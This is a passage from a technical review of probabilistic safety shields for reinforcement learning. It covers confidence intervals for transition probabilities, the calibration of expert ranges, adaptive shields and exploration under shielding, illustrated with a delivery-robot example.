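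The comparison is less informative about confidence intervals in general. The half-width used for UCRL2 was

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,|S|\,\ln(2|A|\,t/\gamma)}{N}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $\gamma$ is the allowed error. In the grid, which has 100 states and four actions, this stays above 1 after 100,000 steps unless the agent has taken the action about 25,000 times in that state. The original algorithm applies this bound to the sum of the errors over all next states, while the experiments applied it to each transition separately. UCRL2's slow progress may therefore have more to do with this very loose formula than with the use of guaranteed intervals. The comparison did not include Clopper-Pearson intervals.

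The paper also describes the PAC rule incorrectly. It divides the half-width among the transitions, when it should divide the allowed error. In the grid, which has 1,450 transitions, this would make the half-width about 0.0001 after 100 observations, and the PAC intervals would hardly differ from point estimates. The two methods gave different results, so the experiments probably used another formula.

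The comparison did not measure the share of intervals that contained the true probability. A rule can find good policies quickly even if its intervals are too narrow, so LUI's success in the comparison cannot replace a confidence guarantee.

In 2026 work on shields that change during training, Brorholt and colleagues kept LUI, PAC intervals and point estimates but not UCRL2. They made LUI the default and said that only the PAC estimator has guarantees for finite data. In most of their environments, a robust shield based on LUI could usually find actions that met the threshold after one or two updates. With PAC intervals, the estimates sometimes never became precise enough. Galesloot and colleagues kept the PAC intervals with smoothed estimates, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues switched to Clopper-Pearson.

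### Intersecting an expert's range with a confidence interval

A designer who wants both an expert's range and a statistical guarantee can compute a confidence interval from the data alone and keep only the part that lies within the range. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with the stated confidence, all their data-based intervals contain the true probabilities. If the expert's ranges are certain to contain them too, the narrowed intervals keep the same confidence, because a probability that lies in both the interval and the range also lies in their intersection.

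If the expert is only 90% confident in a range, and that range is intersected with a 95% confidence interval, the chances of error add up to at most 15%, so the intersection contains the true probability with at least 85% confidence. This holds even if the expert and the program rely on the same records, but not if the expert adjusts the range after seeing which shield it produces.

For the delivery robot, the expert's upper bound of 10% is tighter than Hoeffding's until the robot has completed 228 crossings. The robot still needs 1,153 crossings to get permission, because intersecting the two intervals keeps the tighter bound but doesn't pool the evidence behind them. LUI needs fewer crossings because it counts the expert's judgement as data.

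Before then, the expert's 10% can still be useful under a budget shield, or when a crash is only one of several steps leading to a violation.

If the confidence interval and the expert's range don't overlap, either the expert is wrong or the data are very unusual. For example, if 30 of 100 crossings end in a crash, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 21% to 40%, which is entirely outside the expert's range. But an overlap doesn't confirm the expert's range, because a wide confidence interval overlaps almost any range.

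### Why repeated updates weaken the guarantee

The guarantees for Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals apply to a single interval computed from a number of samples fixed in advance. A shield that changes during training breaks both conditions, because the program recomputes the intervals repeatedly and the number of samples depends on what happened earlier.

Suppose the true crash risk is 5% and a program computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after every crossing. At any fixed number of crossings, the upper bound is below 5% with probability at most 2.5%. But the probability that it has fallen below 5% at least once is 2.5% after 72 crossings, 3.8% after 110 and 4.8% after 142. If the robot continues forever, this probability approaches 100%, though very slowly. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same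 problem in website experiments, where companies monitor results continuously with methods designed for a fixed sample size.

The second problem can occur even with a single interval. Suppose every crossing has a true crash risk of 1%, and each robot keeps crossing until its first crash, after which its shield forbids further crossings. A robot that crashes on its fifth crossing has an observed risk of 20%, and no later successes will lower it. The average observed risk across many such robots is 4.7%.

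Suilen and colleagues use the Markov property to justify applying statistics to whole trajectories. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, they split a trajectory into independent experiments. This works for the outcomes, since the robot's tenth crossing has the same crash risk whatever happened in the first nine. But whether there is a tenth crossing may depend on those earlier outcomes, and the fixed-sample formulas don't account for that.

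In a shielding loop, an upper bound that is too high tends to last longer than one that is too low. When the bound is too low, the shield lets the robot cross, and the new data tend to correct the bound. When the bound is too high, the shield stops the crossings that could correct it.

### Dividing the error over updates

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error among the updates. With ten updates at 95% overall confidence, each gets 0.5%, so the robot needs 1,873 crossings under Hoeffding's inequality instead of 1,153. If the number of updates is unknown, the $j$-th update can use $\delta/(j(j+1))$, because these shares never add up to more than $\delta$.

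This solves the problem of repeated updates, but each update may still use a sample size that depends on earlier outcomes. A designer can avoid this by choosing checkpoints in advance, such as 100, 200, 400, and so on, doubling up to 102,400 crossings. The program recomputes the interval for an action only when that action's count reaches a checkpoint, and gives each of the eleven checkpoints an equal share of the error. The first 400 outcomes, for example, are a fixed sample regardless of why the agent collected them. With an observed risk of 1%, the robot would get permission at 3,200 crossings, the first checkpoint at which the bound is low enough.

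### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true probability at once, with a stated confidence. *Confidence Horizons*, a recent paper on the subject, locates the difference from ordinary intervals in the position of "for all $N$". *Confidence Horizons* (2026) puts it inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence:

$$\Pr\big(\text{for all }N:\ p\in C_N\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

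Ordinary intervals guarantee only that each $C_N$, taken separately, contains $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Howard and colleagues prove that the condition for a confidence sequence is equivalent to the same guarantee holding at any random time, including times that depend on the data. The program can therefore update the shield at any time, and the agent can use earlier results to decide what to try next.

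One of Howard and colleagues' formulas, adapted to outcomes that either happen or don't, gives a half-width of

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2N)+0.72\,\ln(10.4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The robot needs 2,707 crossings with this formula. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is essential, because other methods give tighter intervals. They report that a confidence sequence can stay less than twice as wide as a standard fixed-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

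For rare crashes, a better choice is the method of mixtures, which goes back to the mid-twentieth century. It compares how well a candidate risk $p$ explains the data with the average over all possible risks. With equal weight on every risk between 0 and 1, the program keeps $p$ in the interval as long as

$$p^k(1-p)^{N-k}>\delta\,\frac{k!\,(N-k)!}{(N+1)!}.$$

The fraction on the right is the average of the left-hand side over all $p$. If $p$ is the true risk, the ratio of that average to the left-hand side starts at 1, and its expected value after the next crossing always equals its current value. The probability that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, so the interval is unlikely ever to exclude the true risk.

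Under this rule, the robot needs 158 crossings without a crash, or 210 with one. These counts are about twice those under Clopper-Pearson but less than a fifth of Hoeffding's 1,153, which is valid only for a single fixed sample. When accidents are rare, a designer can therefore get a guarantee that stays valid under repeated updates with less data than the PAC intervals in most of the shielding papers require.

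The confidence level of a confidence sequence applies to all its intervals at once, so the program may also intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones. The intervals then never widen, and a threshold shield without a fallback rule never withdraws a permission. This works only if the true probability stays the same during training.

### What the shielding papers guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues choose the number of simulator samples in advance and compute one shield before training, so the fixed-sample guarantee applies to their procedure. The guarantee covers all of training because the shield doesn't change.

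Galesloot and colleagues also compute one shield from one dataset, so they do not need to correct for repeated updates. However, their dataset consists of whole trajectories, in which the number of times an action appears can depend on earlier outcomes, for example when a crash ends an episode. They do not address this in their proof.

Brorholt and colleagues update the shield repeatedly with data that the agent collects under earlier shields. For their PAC intervals, they divide an allowed error of 10% among the transitions but not among the updates, and they don't use confidence sequences. The 90% confidence therefore applies only to each update separately, even if one ignores that the sample sizes are random. Over ten updates, the errors could add up to 100%, so the argument no longer guarantees anything for the run as a whole.

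The actual error is probably much lower, because successive updates share most of their data and Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative for rare events. The missing correction is therefore more a gap in the proof than a sign that these shields are dangerous. It would matter more with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are less conservative. It does not affect LUI, the default, which has no stated confidence level.

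Brorholt and colleagues also varied the time between updates, but this experiment used LUI and did not measure how often the intervals were wrong. In the aircraft task, the final policy's probability of an unsafe episode was 12.9% with an update every 250 episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000. In the gravity-well task, it rose from 0% to 8.2% between the same two settings. More frequent updates give the intervals more chances to be wrong, but they also change which actions the agent tries, so these results don't show how much each effect contributed.

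## What happens when the expert's model is wrong?

An expert's model can be wrong in two ways. A range can miss the true probability, for example when the expert puts a crossing's crash risk between 1% and 4% and it is really 20%. The graph can also omit a possible transition. Either error voids the shield's guarantee, because the soundness theorems assume that the model contains the true MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state this assumption for unknown environments.

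An error in the expert's model is serious for safety when it understates the worst case. With a 5% threshold, a robust shield that uses the range from 1% to 4% permits crossing, although the true risk is four times the threshold. If the true risk were 0.5%, the range would also be wrong, but the shield would only be more cautious than necessary.

The size of the error also matters. Small errors add up over the steps of a mission, as they do in the bound on lost reward, so a range that ends at 4% when the true value is 4.1% does little harm over a few crossings.

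Omitting an unlikely transition from the model can still lead to great harm over a long mission, especially if the transition affects an action that the model treats as risk-free. Suppose the expert says that waiting always leaves the robot at the kerb, but at each step there is a 0.01% chance that a vehicle mounts the kerb and hits it. Over 10,000 steps of waiting, the robot has a 63% chance of being hit, but under the model the chance is zero. The shield also underestimates the risk of other actions, because it calculates their risk as if the robot could always wait safely afterwards.

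### How often experts' ranges miss the truth

Researchers test experts by asking for ranges on questions with known answers and counting how many ranges contain the answer. If an expert is well calibrated, 90% of their 90% ranges contain it. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from 49 studies in many fields. For each question, the expert gave a middle value and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the answer fell below the range and a 5% chance that it fell above. Far more answers fell near or beyond the ends of the ranges than would have if the experts had been well calibrated.

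In one study, 20 experts on ice sheets each gave a range for the answer to 16 questions. Of the 320 ranges, 173 (54%) contained the true value, 128 missed it, and 19 had it on the edge. The true value was above the upper end in 61 cases (19%), compared with about 5% for a calibrated group. If the ranges had been for crash risks, these 61 errors would have made a shield too permissive.

The experts also tended to make the same mistakes. On one question, the true value was at or above the upper end of 18 of the experts' 20 ranges. Nane and Cooke attribute about 55% of the variation in this study to differences between questions and less than 2% to differences between experts. Asking more people from the same field may therefore not reveal an error.

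Other studies also find that experts' ranges are too narrow. The review *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) cites a finding that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes. On average, their ranges contained 1.82 of the four outcomes (46%), compared with 0.49 for laypeople. Asking experts for a range first and then having them rate their confidence in it can help. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study that used this method, in which 68.1% of the 80% intervals contained the true value. That was better than in earlier studies but still too low.

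Experts aren't always this overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that thousands of forecasters in a three-year tournament were overconfident by only about 3%. Feedback may explain much of the difference between professions. Research summarised in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) found that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they receive consistent, detailed feedback on their errors, as expert bridge players do after each hand. An engineer who sees the result of every brake test may therefore give a good range for brake failures, but few people get regular feedback on their estimates of rare accidents.

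These hit rates may not apply directly to transition probabilities. Most of the questions concerned quantities that could later be measured, but a crash probability can't be observed directly. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* also notes that a common format for eliciting probabilities asks for upper and lower bounds without attaching a percentile to them, so there is no expected hit rate to compare the ranges with.

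### Combining several experts' ranges

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can make overconfidence worse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and contains no value either expert considered likely. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that averaged ranges were accurate in 28 of 49 studies. The test rejected the same hypothesis in only three studies for combinations that gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions.

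Combining the experts' full probability distributions works better, because disagreement then widens the result. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), every expert's 90% ranges were too narrow over 11 test questions, while the combined distribution was usually much wider and better calibrated. The simpler method suggested earlier for a Delphi panel, using a range that covers all the experts' judgements, is called enveloping. Park and Budescu (2015) tested it among several methods in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, and report that combining intervals can reduce individual overconfidence. Enveloping can't correct an error that all the experts share.

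### How LUI corrects a wrong range

When data conflict with an expert's range, LUI switches to the weaker end of the prior strength. In the rule that Suilen and colleagues use, the program updates all upper bounds for an action with the weaker strength if even one outcome's observed frequency exceeds its upper bound, and does the same for the lower bounds if any frequency is below its lower bound.

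Suppose the expert gives a crash risk of [0.01, 0.04], the true risk is 20% and the threshold is 5%. Let $n$ be the weaker strength, $u$ the expert's upper bound, $\theta$ the threshold and $f$ the observed frequency. The upper bound exceeds the threshold, and the robust shield withdraws its permission, when

$$N>\frac{n(\theta-u)}{f-\theta}.$$

If the observed frequency equals the true risk, this gives:

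| Weaker strength | Crossings before permission ends | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 13 |

In an actual run, the robot usually loses permission at its first crash when the strength is 5, at its second when the strength is 100, and at about its fourteenth when the strength is 1,000.

The expert's judgement allows the robot $n(\theta-u)$ extra crashes before it loses its permission. With a strength of 1,000, the prior counts as 1,000 crossings with 40 crashes, ten fewer than the 5% threshold allows. The robot keeps its permission until its own crashes exceed 5% of its crossings by more than ten. If the true risk is 6%, this takes about 1,000 crossings and 60 crashes, because the robot exceeds the threshold by an average of one crash per hundred crossings. A designer can choose the strength by deciding how many excess crashes would be tolerable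 if the expert were wrong.

A conflict can also widen the interval, but only if one bound uses the weaker strength and the other uses the stronger. Suppose the strength ranges from 5 to 100 and a robot has crashed twice in ten crossings. If the expert gave no range for successful crossings, only the upper bounds are in conflict, and the crash interval grows from [0.01, 0.04] to about [0.027, 0.147]. If the designer had first tightened the range for success to [0.96, 0.99], the observed success rate of 80% would also conflict with the lower bound of that range. Both ends of the crash interval would then use the weaker strength, giving about [0.137, 0.147].

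A robust shield blocks the crossing in both cases because the upper bound is the same. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound, so it would still permit crossing in the first case. The narrower interval excludes the true risk of 20%, so width isn't a reliable sign of accuracy after a conflict.

In this example, if the observed frequency equals the true risk, the upper bound stays below that risk because it is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the expert's lower figure. The bound comes within one percentage point of the true risk after $15n$ crossings. This delay matters little at a 5% threshold, but at a 15% threshold and a strength of 1,000, the robot would still be allowed to make about 2,200 crossings, with 440 expected crashes.

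### When the environment changes

Past observations affect LUI in the same way as an expert's judgement, so a sudden change in the environment tests how well it recovers from a wrong prior. Suilen and colleagues tested this on the chain of 30 states. At first, one action moved the agent forward with probability 0.95 and sent it back to the start with probability 0.05, while another action had these probabilities reversed. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, they swapped the transition probabilities, so the agent had to switch to the opposite action.

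The prior strength was capped for this test, because if it grows with every observation, the estimate becomes slow to change after a long record. Suppose the delivery robot has completed 10,000 crossings at a 1% risk, and the risk then rises to 20%. It takes around 2,700 more crossings, with over 500 crashes, before the upper bound exceeds 5%. With the strength capped at 100 and an update after every crossing, it takes about 24 crossings and five crashes.

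LUI was the only method in the test that found optimal policies both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. Suilen and colleagues applied similar caps to the point estimates and UCRL2. They left out PAC intervals, whose guarantees assume fixed probabilities. The agent followed its exploration policy 80% of the time and otherwise chose among the other actions at random. Without this randomness, it may collect too little data on the action that has become better. They ran the same kind of test on the betting game, changing it from favourable to unfavourable.

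A cap slows convergence when the environment doesn't change. If a robot updates after every crossing with a strength of 100, its estimate of a 1% crash risk keeps varying by about 0.7 percentage points, however much data it collects. Meanwhile, the interval shrinks almost to a point, so the shield relies on an inaccurate estimate with almost no margin for error.

The experiment shows that LUI can recover from outdated information, but the experiment used an agent without a shield and measured how well it completed its task. The results therefore don't show how many accidents a shielded agent would have before the model recovered.

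### Transitions missing from the graph

A single observation can prove that the graph is wrong. If reliable sensors record a vehicle hitting the waiting robot even once, waiting is not risk-free. But LUI, as Suilen and colleagues define it, assumes a correct graph, so a program needs a separate rule for adding the missing transition. If the new transition leads to a state that the model doesn't contain, the program could treat that state as unsafe until someone has examined it.

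Until the transition occurs, the program can only bound its probability from above. If the robot waits 1,000 times without incident, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the chance of any other outcome is 0.37%, and more data never bring it to zero. A designer could keep the bound in the model and assume that the unseen outcome is a crash, but the worst-case risk over 100 steps of waiting would then be 31%.

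The alternative is the assumed minimum probability described earlier, $p_{\min}$. To apply it to a whole action, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the outcomes seen so far. If the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, which is too little for another outcome. The program can then conclude, with the stated confidence, that it has seen every outcome.

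Suppose every possible outcome has a probability of at least 1%, and each estimate has a 95% interval. The lower bounds must then add up to more than 99%, which takes 368 tries if the action always has the same result. If two outcomes are equally likely, it takes about 39,000 tries, because the lower bounds add up to one minus the width of one interval, and that width must fall below 1%. This rule can therefore need far more data than waiting long enough for every outcome to appear.

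The expert also chooses the minimum probability, and setting it too high can remove a real danger from the model. Suppose the expert assumes a minimum of 1%, but the vehicle hits the robot in 0.1% of steps. There is a 69% chance that the vehicle doesn't hit the robot in the first 368 steps, and the program would then wrongly conclude that waiting is safe. The experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a known minimum, so they don't show how the shield performs when the assumed minimum is wrong.

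### Possible safeguards

Designers can start by testing the experts on questions with known answers. Cooke and colleagues compared weighting experts' forecasts equally with weighting them by the experts' performance on such questions. Performance weighting scored better in 42 of 49 studies on questions held back for testing. That comparison measured forecast quality, and Suilen and colleagues tested learning with LUI without a shield. The figures for the three safeguards below come from calculations, not experiments.

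The program can raise an alarm when the data-based interval doesn't overlap the expert's range. At a true risk of 20%, three crashes in 15 crossings are enough, because the Clopper-Pearson interval then runs from 4.3% to 48% and the expert's range ends at 4%. Unlike the LUI correction, the alarm takes the same number of crossings however strong the prior is. If the program checks after every crossing and therefore uses the method of mixtures, the alarm comes after six crashes in 30 crossings.

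Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the true risk is 6%, a single Clopper-Pearson check needs about 500 crossings, with 30 crashes, to distinguish it from the expert's upper limit of 4%.

After an alarm, the program can discard the expert's range and return to the data-only bounds. With three crashes in 15 crossings, a robust shield would then block the crossing, because the upper bound on the crash probability is 48%. Bounds from a confidence sequence stay valid no matter when the alarm occurs, as long as the graph is correct and the probabilities don't change.

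A designer can also set a stricter threshold until data confirm the range. With a provisional threshold of 2%, the shield would block the crossing from the start, because the expert's upper bound is 4%. But if a more overconfident expert had set the upper bound at 1%, the shield would still permit the crossing. The stricter threshold protects against moderate underestimates, but it can also block crossings that would have confirmed a correct range.

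## How can the agent collect data that a cautious shield forbids?

A robust shield blocks an action when its worst-case risk is too high. That risk may be high because a long record of crashes shows that the action is dangerous, or because nobody has tried it often enough to rule the danger out. In the second case, more tries would show whether the action is dangerous, but the shield prevents them. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield that overwrites an agent's actions may slow its exploration. With a robust shield and wide intervals, the agent can stop exploring some actions altogether.

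### Dangerous actions and unknown actions

Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two crossings. Based on past records, the old crossing has a crash risk between 6% and 10%. The new crossing has no records, but an expert estimates its risk at between 0.5% and 10%. With a 5% threshold, a robust shield blocks both because it uses only the upper ends of the ranges. The new crossing may be acceptable, but the old one exceeds the threshold even at the lower end of its range, so there is no point in trying it again.

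A program can tell whether an action is allowed, too risky, or undecided by computing its robust and optimistic values. If the robust value meets the requirement, the agent may take the action. If even the optimistic value fails, the action is too risky. The remaining actions are undecided, and more data could change the answer only for these.

Blocking an action also keeps the agent from collecting data about any state it can reach only through that action. If the only way to the north of the town is over the new crossing, and the shield blocks that crossing, the robot collects no data about the roads in the north, and their intervals stay wide too.

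### A shield that changes during training

Brorholt and colleagues built their training loop for a designer who knows the graph but not the probabilities, and who has no simulator. They want a final policy that meets the safety threshold and earns a high reward, with few accidents during training. Limiting accidents conflicts with the other two aims because the agent may have to take risks to find a safer or higher-reward route.

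The program works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, it sets all counts to zero and computes a shield from the starting intervals.
2. At each step, with a probability of 5%, it picks an action at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the permitted action that it currently rates highest.
4. After every step, the program adds the observed transition to its counts and updates the agent's rating of the action. (The learning algorithm is Q-learning, a standard method that keeps one number for each state and action.)
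5. After every 1,000 episodes, it computes new intervals from the counts and a new shield from the intervals.

The default shield is a robust threshold shield based on LUI intervals. It has a lookahead of 100 steps, a threshold $\theta$ of 0.05 and a fallback margin $\kappa$ of 0.01.

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments:

- In *aircraft* (1,665 states), the agent's plane must keep a vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
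- In *antlion* (400 states), an ant has to get around a predator and is more likely to slip towards it the closer it comes.
- In *sinkholes* (400 states), there are several goals of different value, with holes between them.
- In *crossroads* (202 states), the agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, then follows its choice for 100 steps.
- In *gravity* (2,000 states), it visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

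The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. Every final policy was evaluated on its average reward over 1,000 episodes and its exact probability of an unsafe episode, computed with the model checker PRISM. The percentages below therefore describe the final policies and don't count accidents during training.

### Results in the five environments

This table gives the average reward and the probability of an unsafe episode for different times between shield updates. The default is 1,000 episodes.

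| Environment | 250 episodes | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

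Gravity shows most clearly what the agent loses by not knowing the probabilities. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. Under the oracle shield, it earned 19.86 at a risk of 4.5%. Under the default shield, the risk was similar, at 3.9%, but the agent earned only 8.27, less than half its reward under the oracle shield.

In crossroads, the default shield also lowered reward (5.12, against 9.57 without a shield), but for a different reason. The unshielded agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. No amount of exploration would make that road acceptable at a 5% threshold, so forbidding it was correct.

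During training, the agent had about as many accidents under the adaptive shield as under the oracle shield in most environments, and the unshielded agent generally had more. But the adaptive shield restricted where the agent went. In one antlion run of 10,000 episodes, agents under robust shields with LUI or PAC intervals reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while the unshielded and oracle-shielded agents explored much more of the area around their routes.

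Brorholt and colleagues measured the average difference between the model's estimated transition probabilities and the true ones. Most of the improvement came with the first update. After that, the estimates for frequently used transitions kept getting better, but the average barely changed because the agent seldom visited the rest of the environment. An agent doesn't need to learn every probability precisely to avoid danger, so a poor average isn't a failure in itself.

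The first shield was less restrictive than its wide intervals suggest. Almost every action looked unsafe, so the program mostly used the fallback rule, which permits all actions that look equally bad. The shield changed abruptly when it was first updated with real data. In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments, the agent's reward then dropped, and it recovered as the agent learned to act under the new restrictions.

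### Why a robust shield can be less safe

In the aircraft environment, the default policy's risk of 8.3% exceeded the 5% threshold, and robust shields did not produce the safest policies. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route and then uses it often. The intervals along this route narrow while those elsewhere stay wide, so the familiar route looks safer than routes that may be better.

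The delivery robot can get into the same situation. Suppose it has two ways across town and no risk-free alternative:

| Route | True risk | Worst-case risk in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | 3% | 60% |

Neither route meets a 5% threshold, so the program uses the fallback rule. With a margin of one percentage point, the rule permits only the familiar route. More trips narrow that route's interval but provide no data about the other route. The robot stays on a route with a risk of 8% because its shield forbids the one with a risk of 3%.

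This does not contradict the guarantee for robust shields, which applies only when an action meets the threshold. In the aircraft environment, the program used the fallback rule for most decisions even late in training, because learning how a randomly moving plane behaves takes many observations. An optimistic shield would have let the agent try other routes until experience showed they were dangerous.

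### The effect of updates and lookahead

As the table shows, no update interval was best everywhere. In gravity, less frequent updates brought more reward and more risk. One likely reason is that the first shield is permissive, so an agent that gets its first update after 2,000 episodes can explore freely for eight times as long as one that gets it after 250. But in antlion, less frequent updates brought more reward and less risk, and in sinkholes, reward was highest with an update every 500 episodes. The distances between goals may contribute to these differences. Brorholt and colleagues note that in sinkholes and gravity, finding a good route depends heavily on how the agent explores.

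In the gravity environment, a longer lookahead made the shield stricter. The final policy earned a reward of 24.61 with a 47.1% risk at 6 steps, 19.36 with a 13.2% risk at 50 steps, and 1.24 with a 1.5% risk at 200 steps. The 50-step shield matched the oracle shield's reward, but at about three times the risk.

In Crossroads, by contrast, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. It took the risky road with lookaheads of up to 75 steps and the safe one with lookaheads of 100 steps or more. If the 40.1% risk were spread evenly over 100 steps, the first 75 would carry about 32%, and a 75-step lookahead would have been enough to block the road. Most of the danger therefore probably lies near the end. Shortening the lookahead to encourage exploration can cause the shield to miss this kind of delayed risk.

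### Random actions outside the shield

The 5% of random actions are the loop's main source of data on forbidden actions. Brorholt and colleagues also tested a version that chooses its random actions only from the permitted ones. After that shield found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. In some environments the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better ones.

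Random actions are a slow way to collect the missing data. At the kerb, the robot can wait or cross, so half of its random actions are crossings. It therefore makes a forbidden crossing on 2.5% of its decisions there. If the true crash risk is 1%, it needs about 238 crossings before a robust shield based on the default LUI interval permits crossing. That takes about 9,500 decisions, with 2.4 expected crashes. If it starts from the expert's range of 0.1% to 10% with a strength of 100, it needs 125 crossings, which takes 5,000 decisions, with 1.25 expected crashes.

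The shield's guarantee doesn't cover actions that the program picks at random. Suppose one of the robot's four possible moves beside a canal always ends in the water. The shield blocks this move whenever the agent chooses it, but random exploration bypasses the shield and picks the move with a probability of 1.25% at each step. Over 100 steps beside the canal, the robot has a 72% chance of falling in.

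The random choice also doesn't depend on what the program has already learned. If a crossing has a true crash risk of 20%, the robot will keep attempting it on 2.5% of its decisions, even after hundreds of crashes. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected number of crashes is 50.

A designer could avoid most of them by restricting random exploration to undecided actions. For example, after four crashes in 20 crossings, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 5.7%, so even the optimistic value fails the requirement and the program can stop trying the crossing. In the canal example, the graph alone rules out the fatal move, because that move has only one possible outcome. Brorholt and colleagues did not test this restriction. They suggest favoring states and actions that the agent has seldom tried, instead of exploring uniformly at random, which would speed up learning but wouldn't by itself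 rule out the known dangers.

### Starting with an optimistic shield

An optimistic shield permits every action whose safety is still undecided and blocks an action only when the data show that it is too risky. In the experiments, these shields treated almost all actions as safe at first. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the required safety probability, but they kept that probability fixed in their tests.

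How many accidents an optimistic shield allows depends on how often the program updates it. Suppose a crossing has a 20% crash risk and the default LUI interval. If the program updates the shield after every crossing, a crash on any of the first ten crossings is enough to block further ones. If it updates only after 1,000 episodes with one crossing each, the robot will have crashed about 200 times before the first update. Frequent updates therefore matter more for an optimistic shield than for a robust one, at least early in training.

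Frequent updates can also end exploration too soon. A crossing with an acceptable 1% risk has an almost 10% chance of causing a crash in the first ten attempts. The shield would then forbid it, and without further crossings the estimate would never recover. An optimistic shield can therefore have the same problem as a robust one, although only after bad luck and not from missing data alone. Clopper-Pearson intervals are less sensitive to a single crash, because their lower bound after one crash is never above 2.5%.

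Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, went further and let the agent explore before any shield existed. Once it had collected enough records, a program learned an MDP from them and built the first shield, then repeated the process. This suits a partly unknown environment, where the designer may not even have a graph. But the agent is unprotected when it knows least, so the method is hard to justify for a physical robot near a road.

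### Exploring from a safe baseline

A designer who already has a safe policy can set aside part of the accepted risk for exploration. At the start of each mission, the program tosses a biased coin. With probability $q$ the agent follows an exploratory policy that includes the forbidden action, and otherwise it follows the safe baseline. If $b$ is the baseline's worst-case risk, $w$ the exploratory policy's worst-case risk and $p$ the limit for a mission, the total stays within the limit as long as

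$$(1-q)\,b+q\,w\le p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{p-b}{w-b}.$$

For the delivery robot, the baseline could be a risk-free footbridge. If the expert's upper bound on the risk of the crossing is 10% and the risk limit is 5%, the robot can cross in half of its missions. Even with the default interval, whose worst-case risk is almost 100%, it can cross in one mission out of 20. The worst-case risk of a mission, judged before the coin toss, is never above 5%.

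As the data narrow the interval, the program can raise $q$. Suppose it updates a LUI interval after every crossing and exactly 1% of crossings end in a crash. From the default interval, the robot then needs about 690 missions to bring the upper bound down to 5%. From the expert's range with a strength of 100, it needs about 170. (A designer who wants a statistical guarantee needs a confidence sequence instead, and more missions.)

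Tossing a coin to decide whether to cross works only if the risk limit applies to the whole mission. A threshold shield assesses the crossing after the toss, when its worst-case risk is 10%, and blocks it. The coin must also be tossed only once per mission, because a robot that could toss again after each refusal would soon cross every time. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already permits this kind of randomisation, but they did not use it to collect data.

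The baseline's worst-case risk must also be below the limit. If it is 4%, the robot in the example can explore in only one mission out of six. If it is 5%, the robot can't explore at all. A slow but very safe baseline is therefore more useful for learning than a faster one that barely meets the limit.

Another approach is to use a shield that permits more actions as the agent gathers knowledge at runtime. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, 2025) presents a framework in which experts write such shields. The framework uses theorem proving, in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, and gives a probabilistic safety guarantee for the whole system. This guarantee covers the learning period, whereas taking random actions outside the shield offers no such guarantee. The agent can still learn only from what the shield lets it do or observe, so the expert has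 to identify harmless experience that gives information about the dangerous actions.

### Sampling where the result is most sensitive

Every forbidden try carries a risk, so it makes sense to make these tries where they will most narrow the range of possible results. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to calculate where that is. A Markov chain is an MDP with a fixed policy, so the only uncertainty left is in the probabilities.

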